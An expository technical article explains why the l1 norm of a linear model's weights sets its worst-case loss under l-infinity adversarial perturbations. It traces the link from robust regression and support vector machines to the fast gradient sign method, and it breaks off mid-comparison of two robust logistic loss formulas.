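# Dual norms and l-infinity adversarial perturbations: why the l1 norm of the weights governs a linear model's worst-case loss

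## The worst-case loss of a linear model in closed form

An adversarial perturbation is a small change an adversary makes to a machine-learning model's input to worsen its prediction. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where changes too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify a picture with high confidence. Researchers study these attacks by limiting the size of the change and asking how bad the prediction can get within that limit.

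The worst-case loss is hard to compute for most models. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, point out that it can be hard even for a neural network with one hidden layer, because it requires maximising a non-concave function. For a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, it can be derived in a few lines of algebra. If the adversary may change each input coordinate by at most ε, the largest possible change in the output is exactly ε times the l1 norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. If the limit applies to a different norm of the perturbation, the dual of that norm replaces the l1 norm.

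Geneticists and other scientists fit linear models in their own research, often with far more input variables than observations. Theorists also use them as a test case. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) notes that linear models can be analyzed exactly and still reproduce phenomena seen in state-of-the-art systems.

### Linear prediction and its losses

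A linear model takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers (pixel brightnesses, say, or blood measurements), multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Many models also add a constant. The adversary cannot change it, so it stays the same in every step and can be left out of the notation.

In regression, w·x predicts a numerical target y, and the residual y − w·x is the error. In binary classification, the label y is +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of w·x. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the prediction is right, and a larger positive margin means w·x would have to change more to flip the prediction.

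Training means choosing weights that make the average loss over n examples small. *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2024) lists three common losses. The squared loss is (y − w·x)². The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m) for a margin m, is zero when the margin is at least 1 and grows linearly as the margin falls below 1. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), is a smooth curve of roughly the same shape that is always positive. The hinge and logistic losses are margin losses, meaning they depend only on the margin and never rise as it grows.

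A linear model with weights w = (3, −1, 0.5, 0) maps the input x = (0.5, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9) to 1.5 − 0.7 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.9. If the true label is +1, the margin is 0.9, the hinge loss is 0.1 and the logistic loss is about 0.34. If the target is instead the number 1, the residual is 0.1 and the squared loss is 0.01.

### What the adversary may do

The adversary replaces x by x + δ. A perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ, and "size" can mean several things:

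- the l-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute coordinate of δ;
- the l2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is its ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares;
- the l1 norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of its absolute coordinates.

The choice of norm strongly affects what the adversary can do. With ε = 0.1 in the l-infinity norm, the adversary may change all four coordinates of the example by 0.1 at once. With ε = 0.1 in the l2 norm, changing one coordinate by 0.1 means the others can't change at all. Cevher describes the l-infinity norm as the most common choice for adversarial attacks and says the l1 norm leads to sparse attacks, which change few coordinates.

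For one training example, the adversary's problem is to find the δ within budget that makes the loss largest. This is the inner maximisation. Adversarial training puts a minimisation over the weights around it:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(yᵢ, w·(xᵢ + δᵢ))

As written, this problem requires n separate searches in d dimensions for every trial value of w. But w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ, so the perturbation affects the loss only through the number w·δ. We therefore only need to find how large w·δ can get.

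### The largest shift in the output

The dual norm of w is by definition the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. Scaling δ scales w·δ by the same factor, so under a budget of ‖δ‖ ≤ ε the largest value is ε times the dual norm.

For the l-infinity norm, one can work the dual norm out coordinate by coordinate. The sum w·δ has one term wⱼδⱼ for each coordinate, and the budget requires |δⱼ| ≤ ε for each coordinate separately. Spending on one coordinate takes nothing away from another, so the adversary can maximise each term by itself. No term can exceed ε|wⱼ|. It equals ε|wⱼ| when δⱼ is ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one, or in short when δⱼ = ε sign(wⱼ). Adding up the terms gives

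max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

Lecture notes from MIT (2018) make the same choice of δ for a linear regression model. In the four-weight example with ε = 0.1, the terms are 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, which sum to a shift of 0.45. The last weight is zero, so perturbing that coordinate has no effect on the output. Reversing the sign of δ lowers the output by 0.45 instead of raising it.

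Under an l2 constraint, a larger change to one coordinate leaves less room to change the others, so the adversary does best by changing coordinates with larger weights more. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, to find the optimum. The maximum shift is therefore ε‖w‖₂, attained at δ = εw/‖w‖₂. (Chan minimises the output instead of maximising it, so the lecture's signs are reversed.) The l2 norm is its own dual. For the four weights, ‖w‖₂ is √10.25, about 3.20, and the shift is about 0.32.

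Each solution is suboptimal under the other's budget. Scaled to Euclidean length 0.1, the sign pattern (1, −1, 1, 0) moves the output by only 0.26, because a third of its squared length goes to a coordinate with weight 0.5. The best l2 perturbation satisfies the l-infinity budget, but it moves the second coordinate by 0.03 and the third by 0.016, although the budget allows 0.1 for each.

| Budget of 0.1 on δ in | Dual norm of w | A worst perturbation | Shift |
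|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | l1: 4.5 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.45 |
| l2 | l2: 3.20 | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016, 0) | 0.32 |
| l1 | l-infinity: 3 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.30 |

All three rows are cases of Hölder's inequality. For p ≥ 1 the lp norm of δ is (Σⱼ|δⱼ|^p)^(1/p), with the largest absolute coordinate as the limit when p goes to infinity. Hölder's inequality is

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1

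For every w, some nonzero δ makes the two sides of Hölder's inequality equal, so the lq norm is the dual of the lp norm. The pair p = ∞, q = 1 covers the l-infinity budget, and p = q = 2 gives Cauchy–Schwarz. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the δ that achieves equality has entries δⱼ proportional to sign(wⱼ)|wⱼ|^(q−1). This expression is wⱼ at q = 2 and approaches sign(wⱼ) as q falls towards 1.

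*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) expresses the worst perturbation for any norm, including those outside the lp family, through a subgradient of the dual norm. A subgradient is a vector v that acts as a slope of ‖w‖* at w, even where the norm has a kink. The adversary moves along v, scaled to use the full budget. A subgradient of the l1 norm is sign(w), with any value from −1 to 1 allowed where a weight is zero, and the subgradient of the l2 norm is w/‖w‖₂, so this method gives both solutions above.

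### Margin losses

The step from the output to the loss is short for classification. After the perturbation the margin is y w·x + y w·δ. Since y is +1 or −1, multiplying δ by y does not change its size, and the smallest value the adversary can force is

y w·x − ε‖w‖₁

at δ = −εy sign(w). *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) obtains this minimum directly from the definition of the dual norm. Now let g be any loss that depends on the margin and never rises as the margin grows. Such a loss is largest where the margin is smallest, and so

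max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of g(y w·(x + δ)) = g(y w·x − ε‖w‖₁)

In the example, the adversary moves the input to (0.4, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9). The margin drops from 0.9 to 0.45, the hinge loss rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and the logistic loss rises from 0.34 to 0.49. An l2 adversary with the same ε would leave a margin of 0.58 and a hinge loss of 0.42. For a different input with a margin of 0.4, the l-infinity attack would reduce the margin to −0.05, causing the model to misclassify it, while the l2 attack would leave it correctly classified with a margin of 0.08.

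The worst δ does not depend on x, so for a given linear classifier, one perturbation is the worst for every example with label +1, and its negative is the worst for every example with label −1.

This argument does not require the loss to be convex. Yin and colleagues assume only that the loss is non-increasing in the margin, bounded, and limited in how steeply it can change, and they need only monotonicity to move the maximum inside the loss. The only convex losses that satisfy their assumptions are constant, because a convex function that is bounded above on the whole real line must be constant. The formula also works for the error count, a non-convex loss that is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A linear classifier gets an example right under every allowed perturbation exactly when y w·x exceeds ε‖w‖₁.

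The same derivation applies to the last layer of a neural network if the adversary perturbs that layer's input rather than the network's. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) applies it this way to the hinge and logistic losses, using a general norm and its dual. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) start their analysis of adversarial logistic regression from the l-infinity version, where the worst-case loss on each example is log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)).

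The crude loss g(m) = −m, which rewards large margins, shows how subtracting ε‖w‖₁ affects the weights. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* treats this loss for weights of l2 norm at most 1. If u is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training examples, the average worst-case margin is u·w − ε‖w‖₁, which is a sum of separate terms uⱼwⱼ − ε|wⱼ|. When |uⱼ| is below ε, any nonzero wⱼ loses more margin to the adversary than it gains from the data, so the best wⱼ is zero. The other weights are proportional to uⱼ after it has moved towards zero by ε. If no |uⱼ| exceeds ε, the best weight vector is zero. Because this loss is linear, ε‖w‖₁ becomes an ordinary penalty added to the average loss, whereas with the hinge and logistic losses it stays inside the loss function.

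### Regression and other convex losses

In regression the adversary wants the residual to be far from zero in either direction. The perturbed residual is (y − w·x) − w·δ, and w·δ can take any value from −ε‖w‖₁ to ε‖w‖₁. The best move is to push the residual further in the direction it already points, with δ = −ε sign(y − w·x) sign(w). Its absolute value then becomes

|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁

and any loss that never falls as the absolute residual grows takes its largest value there. For the squared loss this gives (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)², which Ribeiro and colleagues prove for a general norm and its dual in their 2023 paper. In the example the absolute residual rises from 0.1 to 0.55 and the squared loss from 0.01 to 0.3025. Expanding the square splits that figure into 0.01 for the original error, 0.2025 for the squared shift, and 0.09 for a cross term that multiplies the two. The cross term means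 the adversary does more damage, in squared loss, to examples that the model already fits badly.

Unlike in the margin case, the worst δ here depends on the example through the sign of its residual. When the residual is exactly zero, both directions increase the loss equally, as Maurya and colleagues note in their closed form for the squared loss.

The margin formula and the residual formula are easy to mix up when someone trains a classifier with squared loss on labels of +1 and −1. That loss equals (1 − m)² for a margin m, but it is not a margin loss because it also penalises margins above 1. Suppose the margin is 1.5 and the shift is 0.45 as before. Putting the reduced margin of 1.05 into the loss gives 0.0025, which is less than the loss of 0.25 with no attack. The adversary would instead raise the margin to 1.95, for a loss of 0.9025. The residual formula gives this worst-case loss correctly,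 since (|1 − 1.5| + 0.45)² = 0.95² = 0.9025.

Some losses fit neither pattern. Suppose the loss equals the error when the prediction is too low and three times the error when it is too high. With an output of 0.9 and a target of 1, the loss is 0.1. The adversary can put the output anywhere between 0.45 and 1.35. Lowering it to 0.45 gives a loss of 0.55, while raising it to 1.35 gives 3 × 0.35 = 1.05, so the worst perturbation raises the output even though the original prediction was too low.

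What saves the closed form in such cases is convexity. The reachable outputs form an interval centred on w·x with half-width ε‖w‖₁, and every point of the interval is a weighted average of its two ends. A convex function at a weighted average is never larger than the same weighted average of its values at the ends, and so never larger than the bigger of the two. The adversary can therefore ignore the interior:

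max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(w·(x + δ)) = the larger of L(w·x − ε‖w‖₁) and L(w·x + ε‖w‖₁)

This is a special case of a theorem that Ribeiro and colleagues prove differently. They write the loss as the upper envelope of the straight lines below it, which is possible for any convex function that meets a mild continuity condition. The adversary can raise the value of a line of slope u by |u|ε times the dual norm of the weights. Because |u| is the larger of u and −u, the worst-case loss is the larger of the losses at the two ends of the interval. Their theorem also covers inputs with infinitely many coordinates, with the norm on the dual space replacing ‖w‖₁.

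Either monotonicity or convexity of the loss is enough to solve the inner maximisation. If the loss is monotone in the margin, the adversary knows which end of the interval to pick without evaluating the loss. If the loss is convex, the adversary has to compare its values at the two ends. With neither property, the worst output may lie inside the interval, and the adversary has to search for it, but the search is one-dimensional however many coordinates the input has.

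### Convexity in the weights

Solving the adversary's problem leaves the learner's. With a margin loss, adversarial training now reads

minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ g(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁)

If the margin loss g is convex and non-increasing, the worst-case loss is convex in w, so every local minimum is global. Any norm is convex, so the worst-case margin y w·x − ε‖w‖₁ is concave in w, which means that its value at the average of two weight vectors is at least the average of its two values. Because g is non-increasing, the loss at the average weight vector is at most g of the average margin. Because g is convex, this is at most the average of the two losses. The hinge and logistic losses satisfy both conditions. A non-convex margin loss such as the error count still has an exact worst case, but minimising it is a non-convex problem.

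A quicker proof that the worst-case loss is convex in w doesn't use the closed form. For each fixed δ, a convex loss of w·(x + δ) is convex in w, and the maximum of any collection of convex functions is convex. This proof doesn't require monotonicity, so it also covers the squared loss and the lopsided loss above. A non-increasing g guarantees that the maximum over δ equals g(y w·x − ε‖w‖₁).

One can train without writing down the closed-form loss. Maurya and colleagues compute the worst perturbation for each example at each step of gradient descent, add it to the input, and take the gradient with respect to w, holding the perturbation fixed. For an l-infinity budget and a differentiable margin loss g, that gradient is g′, evaluated at the worst-case margin, times (yx − ε sign(w)). The closed-form loss g(y w·x − ε‖w‖₁) has the same gradient wherever no weight is zero.

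The l1 norm has a kink, and so no gradient, wherever a weight is zero. Feng and Paudice follow the usual convention, also used by PyTorch, and set the corresponding component of the slope to zero. They assume data that a linear classifier can separate even after the worst perturbations, and show that on any one such dataset the adversarial logistic loss falls roughly as 1/t after t steps of gradient descent with a constant step size. But the constant in that rate depends on the data. Although the loss is convex and so has no bad local minima, for any radius ε and any number of steps they construct a dataset on which the loss is still a fixed distance from its minimum after that many steps.

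The closed form also suggests a way to remove the kink from the objective. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, replace ε‖w‖₁ inside the loss with a new variable s and require s ≥ ε‖w‖₁. Since g is non-increasing, a larger s never lowers the loss, so the minimum is unchanged. The kink is now in the constraint, and the objective is smooth if g is. Each iteration of their method takes an ordinary gradient step and then projects back onto the constraint, which for the l-infinity budget means sorting the weights by size and shrinking them. The guaranteed error after k steps falls as 1/k, or as 1/k² with a standard acceleration, compared with 1/√k for gradient descent on freshly perturbed examples. For regression, they build a separate solver from repeated least-squares fits. On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, it finished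 in under five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not converged after a day.

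## 1997–2019: when bounded noise equals a norm penalty

Researchers linked worst-case noise to norm penalties well before anyone studied adversarial examples. The link comes from robust optimisation, a field that grew quickly in the late 1990s after work by Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski, Laurent El Ghaoui and others. Robust optimisation describes uncertainty by a set of possible data instead of a probability distribution, and looks for a solution that works for all the data in that set (see the 2008 survey by Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*).

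The first people to apply this idea to regression were concerned with measurement error rather than attackers, but their problem has the same form as adversarial training. The main difference is that they usually set one budget for the noise in the whole data table, whereas adversarial training gives each example its own. With a single budget, the norm of the weights can be moved outside the loss as an ordinary penalty, but with separate budgets it generally stays inside the loss.

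### A Frobenius bound and the Euclidean penalty

Write the n inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the targets as a vector y. Least squares chooses w to minimise ‖y − Xw‖₂, the square root of the sum of squared residuals. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) assume that X and y are "unknown but bounded". The noise may add a matrix ΔX to X and a vector Δy to y, and the only restriction is on the Frobenius norm of the two together, which is the square root of the sum of all their squared entries. If that norm is at most ρ, the worst case for given weights is

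max ‖(y + Δy) − (X + ΔX)w‖₂ = ‖y − Xw‖₂ + ρ√(‖w‖₂² + 1)

The noise changes the residual vector by Δy − ΔX w, which is the matrix [ΔX Δy] times the vector (−w, 1). Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each row shows that the length of this change is at most ρ√(‖w‖₂² + 1). The triangle inequality then gives the right-hand side as an upper bound. The noise reaches this bound if every row of [ΔX Δy] is a multiple of (−w, 1) and the multiples are proportional to the residuals, because the change then points in the same direction as the residual vector.

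If the targets are exact, the 1 under the root disappears and the penalty is ρ‖w‖₂. This is a form of ridge regression (Tikhonov regularisation). The usual version squares both terms, which changes the coefficient that produces a given solution but leaves the family of solutions essentially the same.

El Ghaoui and Lebret saw a practical advantage in the new reading because the ridge regression coefficient, which the user must otherwise choose somehow, equals the size of the data error. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997) had posed a similar problem, also with known error bounds, four months earlier in a conference paper, *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) write in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* that El Ghaoui and Lebret were apparently the first to discover the connection between robustness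 and regularisation.

### Column budgets and the lasso

The lasso is least squares with an l1 penalty in place of the Euclidean one. Statisticians value it because it sets many weights to exactly zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) point out in *Robust Regression and Lasso* that none of the earlier robust formulations had this property, and they obtain it by changing the shape of the noise set.

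Each column of X holds one feature, measured on all n examples. Let Δ_j be the noise in column j, and give each column its own budget, ‖Δ_j‖₂ ≤ c_j, with no joint limit across columns. The theorem is that for every w

max ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖₂ = ‖y − Xw‖₂ + Σⱼ c_j|w_j|

The proof takes two steps. The noisy residual vector is r − Σⱼ w_jΔ_j, where r = y − Xw. By the triangle inequality its length is at most ‖r‖₂ + Σⱼ |w_j|‖Δ_j‖₂, and so at most the right-hand side. For the other direction, let u be the unit vector r/‖r‖₂, or any unit vector if r is zero, and choose

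Δ_j = −c_j sign(w_j) u

Each column's perturbation then adds c_j|w_j| to the residual vector along u. The total is Σⱼ c_j|w_j|, so the bound holds with equality. Since this is true for every w, the robust and penalised problems have the same solutions. When the columns are normalised and have equal budgets, the penalised problem is the lasso with an unsquared residual norm.

The l1 norm appears because each feature has its own bound, as in the worst-case shift of a single prediction. Xu and colleagues also bound the columns jointly. If some symmetric norm of the list of column sizes (‖Δ₁‖₂, …, ‖Δ_d‖₂) is at most c, the penalty is c times the dual norm of w. Bounding the largest column size gives the l1 penalty. Bounding the Euclidean norm of the list, which equals the Frobenius norm of Δ, gives the ridge penalty again.

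The noise can also explain why some weights are exactly zero. Moving w_j slightly away from zero, in the direction that improves the fit, reduces ‖r‖₂ at a rate |X_j·u|, where X_j is column j, and raises the penalty at a rate c_j. So the weight stays at zero when |X_j·u| ≤ c_j. In exactly that case, the allowed noise can make column j orthogonal to the residual, so the feature could not improve the fit. Roughly, a feature gets a nonzero weight only if it stays relevant under every allowed perturbation.

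### Regression with a separate budget for each example

An l-infinity adversary who attacks each example separately may change every entry of X by at most ε. Each absolute residual |r_i| then grows by ε‖w‖₁, as the closed form for regression says, and the root of the summed squares becomes

√(Σᵢ (|r_i| + ε‖w‖₁)²)

This is the length of a sum of two vectors. One has entries |r_i| and the other has ε‖w‖₁ in all n places, so their lengths are ‖r‖₂ and ε√n‖w‖₁. The triangle inequality gives

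√(Σᵢ (|r_i| + ε‖w‖₁)²) ≤ ‖r‖₂ + ε√n‖w‖₁

When ε and w are nonzero, equality holds exactly when all residuals have the same absolute size.

The right-hand side is the objective of Xu and colleagues with c_j = ε√n for every column. A column whose n entries are all at most ε in size has Euclidean length at most ε√n, so the column budgets allow every perturbation available to the per-example adversary. They also allow larger changes to some examples if the changes to others are smaller. The worst Δ_j above is proportional to the residuals, so it perturbs badly fitted examples most and may change some of their entries by more than ε.

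This example reuses the weights (3, −1, 0.5, 0) with ε = 0.1, which gives a shift of 0.45, and has two training examples. The residual vector has length 0.5 in each row below.

| Absolute residuals | Worst case, each entry within 0.1 | Worst case, each column within 0.1√2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.354 and 0.354 | 1.136 | 1.136 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 1.134 | 1.136 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 1.051 | 1.136 |

The gap is small when the residuals are similar and grows as they become uneven. In the last row, the column budgets allow all the noise to go to the second example, which shifts its prediction by 0.64 instead of 0.45.

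The gap comes from the squared loss. If training minimises the sum of absolute residuals, the per-example adversary adds exactly nε‖w‖₁ whatever the residuals are. If it minimises the largest absolute residual, the adversary adds ε‖w‖₁. In both cases the l1 norm is an ordinary penalty, even though each example has its own perturbation budget.

### Support vector machines and separability

A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss plus a norm penalty. In a second paper of the same year, *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) derive that penalty from noise too. Earlier robust classifiers had given every example its own noise set, and the main change in this paper is a limit on the total. In the l-infinity case the limit is

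‖δ₁‖∞ + … + ‖δ_n‖∞ ≤ c

Let m_i = y_i w·x_i be the margin of example i. If no linear classifier separates the two classes in the training data, then for every w

max Σᵢ max(0, 1 − y_i w·(x_i + δ_i)) = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − m_i) + c‖w‖₁

For any other norm on the noise, its dual replaces the l1 norm. The theorem also allows the model to have a constant term.

The right-hand side is an upper bound whether or not the data are separable. A perturbation δ_i lowers the margin by at most ‖δ_i‖∞‖w‖₁, and the hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls. Summed over the examples, the loss therefore rises by at most c‖w‖₁.

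The bound is exact because the data are non-separable, which means that for any w, at least one example is on the boundary or on the wrong side of it. The hinge loss of that example is already positive and grows one for one as its margin falls, so applying the whole noise budget c to it raises the total loss by exactly c‖w‖₁. The result is therefore the same if only a single example may be perturbed, by up to c.

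An example with one feature shows that the robust and penalised problems can have different solutions when the data are separable. Put one example with label +1 at x = 2 and one with label −1 at x = −2, and let c = 0.5. For positive w, both margins are 2w, and the penalised objective, 2 max(0, 1 − 2w) + 0.5w, has its minimum at w = 0.5. At w = 1, both margins are 2, and spending the whole budget on one example lowers its margin only to 1.5. The worst-case hinge loss is therefore zero, while the penalised objective is 0.5. The worst-case loss is zero for every w from 2/3 upwards, so the robust problem does not penalise large weights.

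High-dimensional models can often separate their training data. Xu and colleagues note that some common feature mappings, such as the Gaussian kernel's, always make the data separable. When the data are separable, the penalised loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but may not equal it.

With a separate budget ε for each example, the total worst-case hinge loss is

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − m_i + ε‖w‖₁)

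and the norm stays inside every term. An example with a margin above 1 + ε‖w‖₁ contributes nothing, however large the norm is. If every margin is at most 1, all the terms are positive and the norm comes out as nε‖w‖₁. In between, only some examples pay, and not all of those pay the full amount.

Whether separate budgets are harsher than a shared one depends on what stays fixed in the comparison. Xu and colleagues call separate budgets overly conservative because they compare a shared total of c with a set in which each of the n examples may move by c. The total noise can then reach nc, and so can the penalty coefficient. If the totals are equal, with a budget of ε = c/n for each example, the shared budget is harsher because it allows every attack that the separate budgets allow, plus attacks that concentrate on a few examples.

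The same paper uses the shared budget to explain why support vector machines work on new data. It treats the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. As the sample grows, almost every test example can be paired with a training example that has the same label and lies within any fixed distance, and the norm penalty bounds the extra loss from moving one to the other. The resulting proof that the method is consistent doesn't need the usual measures of how complex the class of classifiers is.

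In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) apply robust optimisation to neural networks and return to separate budgets. They give each training example its own uncertainty set and minimise the sum of the worst-case losses, which is adversarial training as defined earlier. They cite the ridge, lasso and support vector machine results as evidence of a strong connection between robust optimisation and regularisation. But in all three results the examples share a budget, so none shows that adversarial training is equivalent to training with a penalty.

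### An average budget over distributions

Later work drops the separability condition by letting the adversary split an example's probability and move only part of it. The training set defines an empirical distribution, with probability 1/n on each example. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. In distributionally robust optimisation, the adversary may choose any distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the empirical one. The examples have a shared budget, since ε limits the average movement.

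Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) worked this out for the logistic loss in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*. They measure the distance between two examples by a norm on the inputs plus a charge κ for flipping the label. As κ goes to infinity, the worst-case expected loss becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + ε‖w‖*

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm, so an l-infinity distance gives the l1 penalty. For finite κ there is a second penalty. Flipping the label of an example with margin m raises its logistic loss by exactly m, which pays off for the adversary when m is larger than κ times the price of a unit of budget. The extra term adds up these gains. The authors regard a finite κ as more realistic for most applications, because an infinite one assumes that every label is correct.

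Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, rule out label changes from the start by making the label charge infinite. They prove the same formula for the logistic and hinge losses without assuming that the data are non-separable. In the two-example case above, at w = 1, noise with a total budget of 0.5, or 0.25 per example on average, could do no damage. A Wasserstein adversary with ε = 0.25 can move 1% of the total probability 25 units, from x = 2 to x = −23, for an average distance of 0.25. The moved fraction has a margin of −23 and a hinge loss of 24, so the expected loss is 0.24. Moving a smaller fraction further brings the expected loss arbitrarily close to ε|w| = 0.25, though no distribution reaches it.

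The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives a general result for losses that are convex in the data, when the data may lie anywhere in space. The worst-case expected loss equals the average loss plus ε times the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the loss can change. For the hinge and logistic losses, that rate is the dual norm of w. The equality can fail when the data are bounded. In one of the tutorial's examples, which has the same form as the hinge loss at margin 2, a bound that stops the adversary from moving probability more than 2 units cuts the worst-case loss from ε to ε/2. Pixel brightnesses are also bounded, so for images the penalty can overstate the loss a Wasserstein adversary can cause.

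The squared loss needs a different cost. It grows faster than linearly, so an adversary who pays by distance could make the expected loss infinite by sending ever smaller fractions ever further away. Blanchet and colleagues therefore charge the squared distance, with an average budget of ε², and again forbid changes to the targets. With MSE for the mean squared residual, the worst case for an l-infinity distance is

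(√MSE + ε‖w‖₁)²

The solution to this problem is the square-root lasso, which minimises √MSE plus a multiple of the l1 norm. The adversary does best by perturbing each example in proportion to its residual, which scales all residuals up by the same factor. For the per-example adversary, the triangle inequality shows that the square root of the mean squared loss minimised by adversarial training is at most √MSE + ε‖w‖₁. This bound is the square-root lasso objective at the same ε.

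Blanchet and colleagues also allow noise in the targets, which replaces the norm of w with the norm of the longer vector (−w, 1). With Euclidean distance, that norm is √(‖w‖₂² + 1), as in El Ghaoui and Lebret's formula. With l-infinity distance, it is ‖w‖₁ + 1, and because the extra 1 is constant, the solution is still that of the square-root lasso.

Statisticians liked the distributional version partly because it gave them a way to choose the size of the penalty. In the 2015 logistic regression paper, the radius is large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with high probability. For large samples that radius shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so with 100 features, halving it takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as much data. Blanchet and colleagues require only that the ball contain, with a chosen probability, some distribution for which the true weights are optimal. Under regularity conditions the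 coefficient of the square-root lasso then shrinks as √(log d / n), in line with what high-dimensional statisticians recommend for other reasons. In their experiments on simulated and real data, this choice performed about as well as cross-validation, which refits the model for many candidate coefficients.

Adversarial training is a limiting case of this family. Capping the average p-th power of the distance moved at ε^p restricts long moves more and more as p grows. In the limit, as the 2019 tutorial derives, no part of any example may move further than ε, so the adversary can no longer offset a longer move of one example with a shorter move of another. For a linear classifier with a margin loss, this puts ε‖w‖₁ back inside each example's loss.

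## 2014–2018: the sign attack and the l1 norm inside the logistic loss

The best-known derivation of a logistic loss with ε‖w‖₁ inside it was a by-product of research into why tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had found such changes with a slow numerical search. They tentatively suggested that the altered images are like the rational numbers among the reals, so rare that a test set almost never contains one, but so dense that one lies next to every test image. On this view, deep networks have countless small pockets of error because they are so non-linear.

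Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, nearly the opposite of the earlier explanation that non-linearity creates pockets of misclassified inputs. They pointed out that softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes, can be fooled in the same way.

### The fast gradient sign method

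They start from the precision of an 8-bit image, which stores brightness in steps of 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should ignore any change smaller than one step. But a linear model's output can shift by ε‖w‖₁, which can be large when there are many pixels, even though no single pixel has changed noticeably.

To attack a network, Goodfellow and colleagues treat its loss J as if it were linear near the input x:

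J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ·∇ₓJ

The gradient ∇ₓJ now plays the part of the weights, so the best perturbation within an l-infinity budget is

δ = ε sign(∇ₓJ)

This attack, the fast gradient sign method, needs one gradient per example, which takes about as much computation as a training step on that example. The earlier search required solving an optimisation problem for every image.

For a network the method is an approximation, but for logistic regression it is exact. Let m = y(w·x + b) be the margin and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the logistic function. The gradient of log(1 + e^(−m)) with respect to x is −yσ(−m)w. Since σ(−m) is positive, the sign of the gradient is −y sign(w), and the attack is δ = −εy sign(w). This is the worst-case perturbation found earlier for any margin loss.

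Goodfellow and colleagues tested the sign attack on a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The model's error rate was 1.6% on unchanged test images and 99% on images attacked with ε = 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

The closed form gives this result a geometric meaning. An example's distance to the decision boundary, measured in the l-infinity norm, is

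D = y(w·x + b)/‖w‖₁

with a negative value for a misclassified example. An attack with budget ε succeeds when D is below ε, so 99% of the test digits had D of at most about 0.25. A quarter of the brightness range is a visible change, but people can still read the digits, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. For photographs the numbers are far smaller: the paper's best-known picture shows GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier, changing its answer at ε = 0.007.

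The attack also worked on networks that are only partly linear. A maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked MNIST digits at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training a maxout network on digits with random changes of ±ε in every pixel hardly helped, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits. Random changes mostly cancel in the sum w·δ, whereas the attack chooses the signs so that every term moves the sum in the same direction.

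Goodfellow and colleagues also argued against pockets on the grounds that an image made to fool one model often fools others. If the models are all roughly linear and have learned similar weights, the same direction should fool all of them. They tested images made to fool a maxout network on two simpler models, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. The units of a radial basis function network respond only to inputs near a stored point, so they behave much less linearly.

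### The robust logistic loss and a missing label

With the constant b included, the worst-case logistic loss from earlier is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

The formula printed in the 2014 paper is slightly different:

log(1 + exp(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)))

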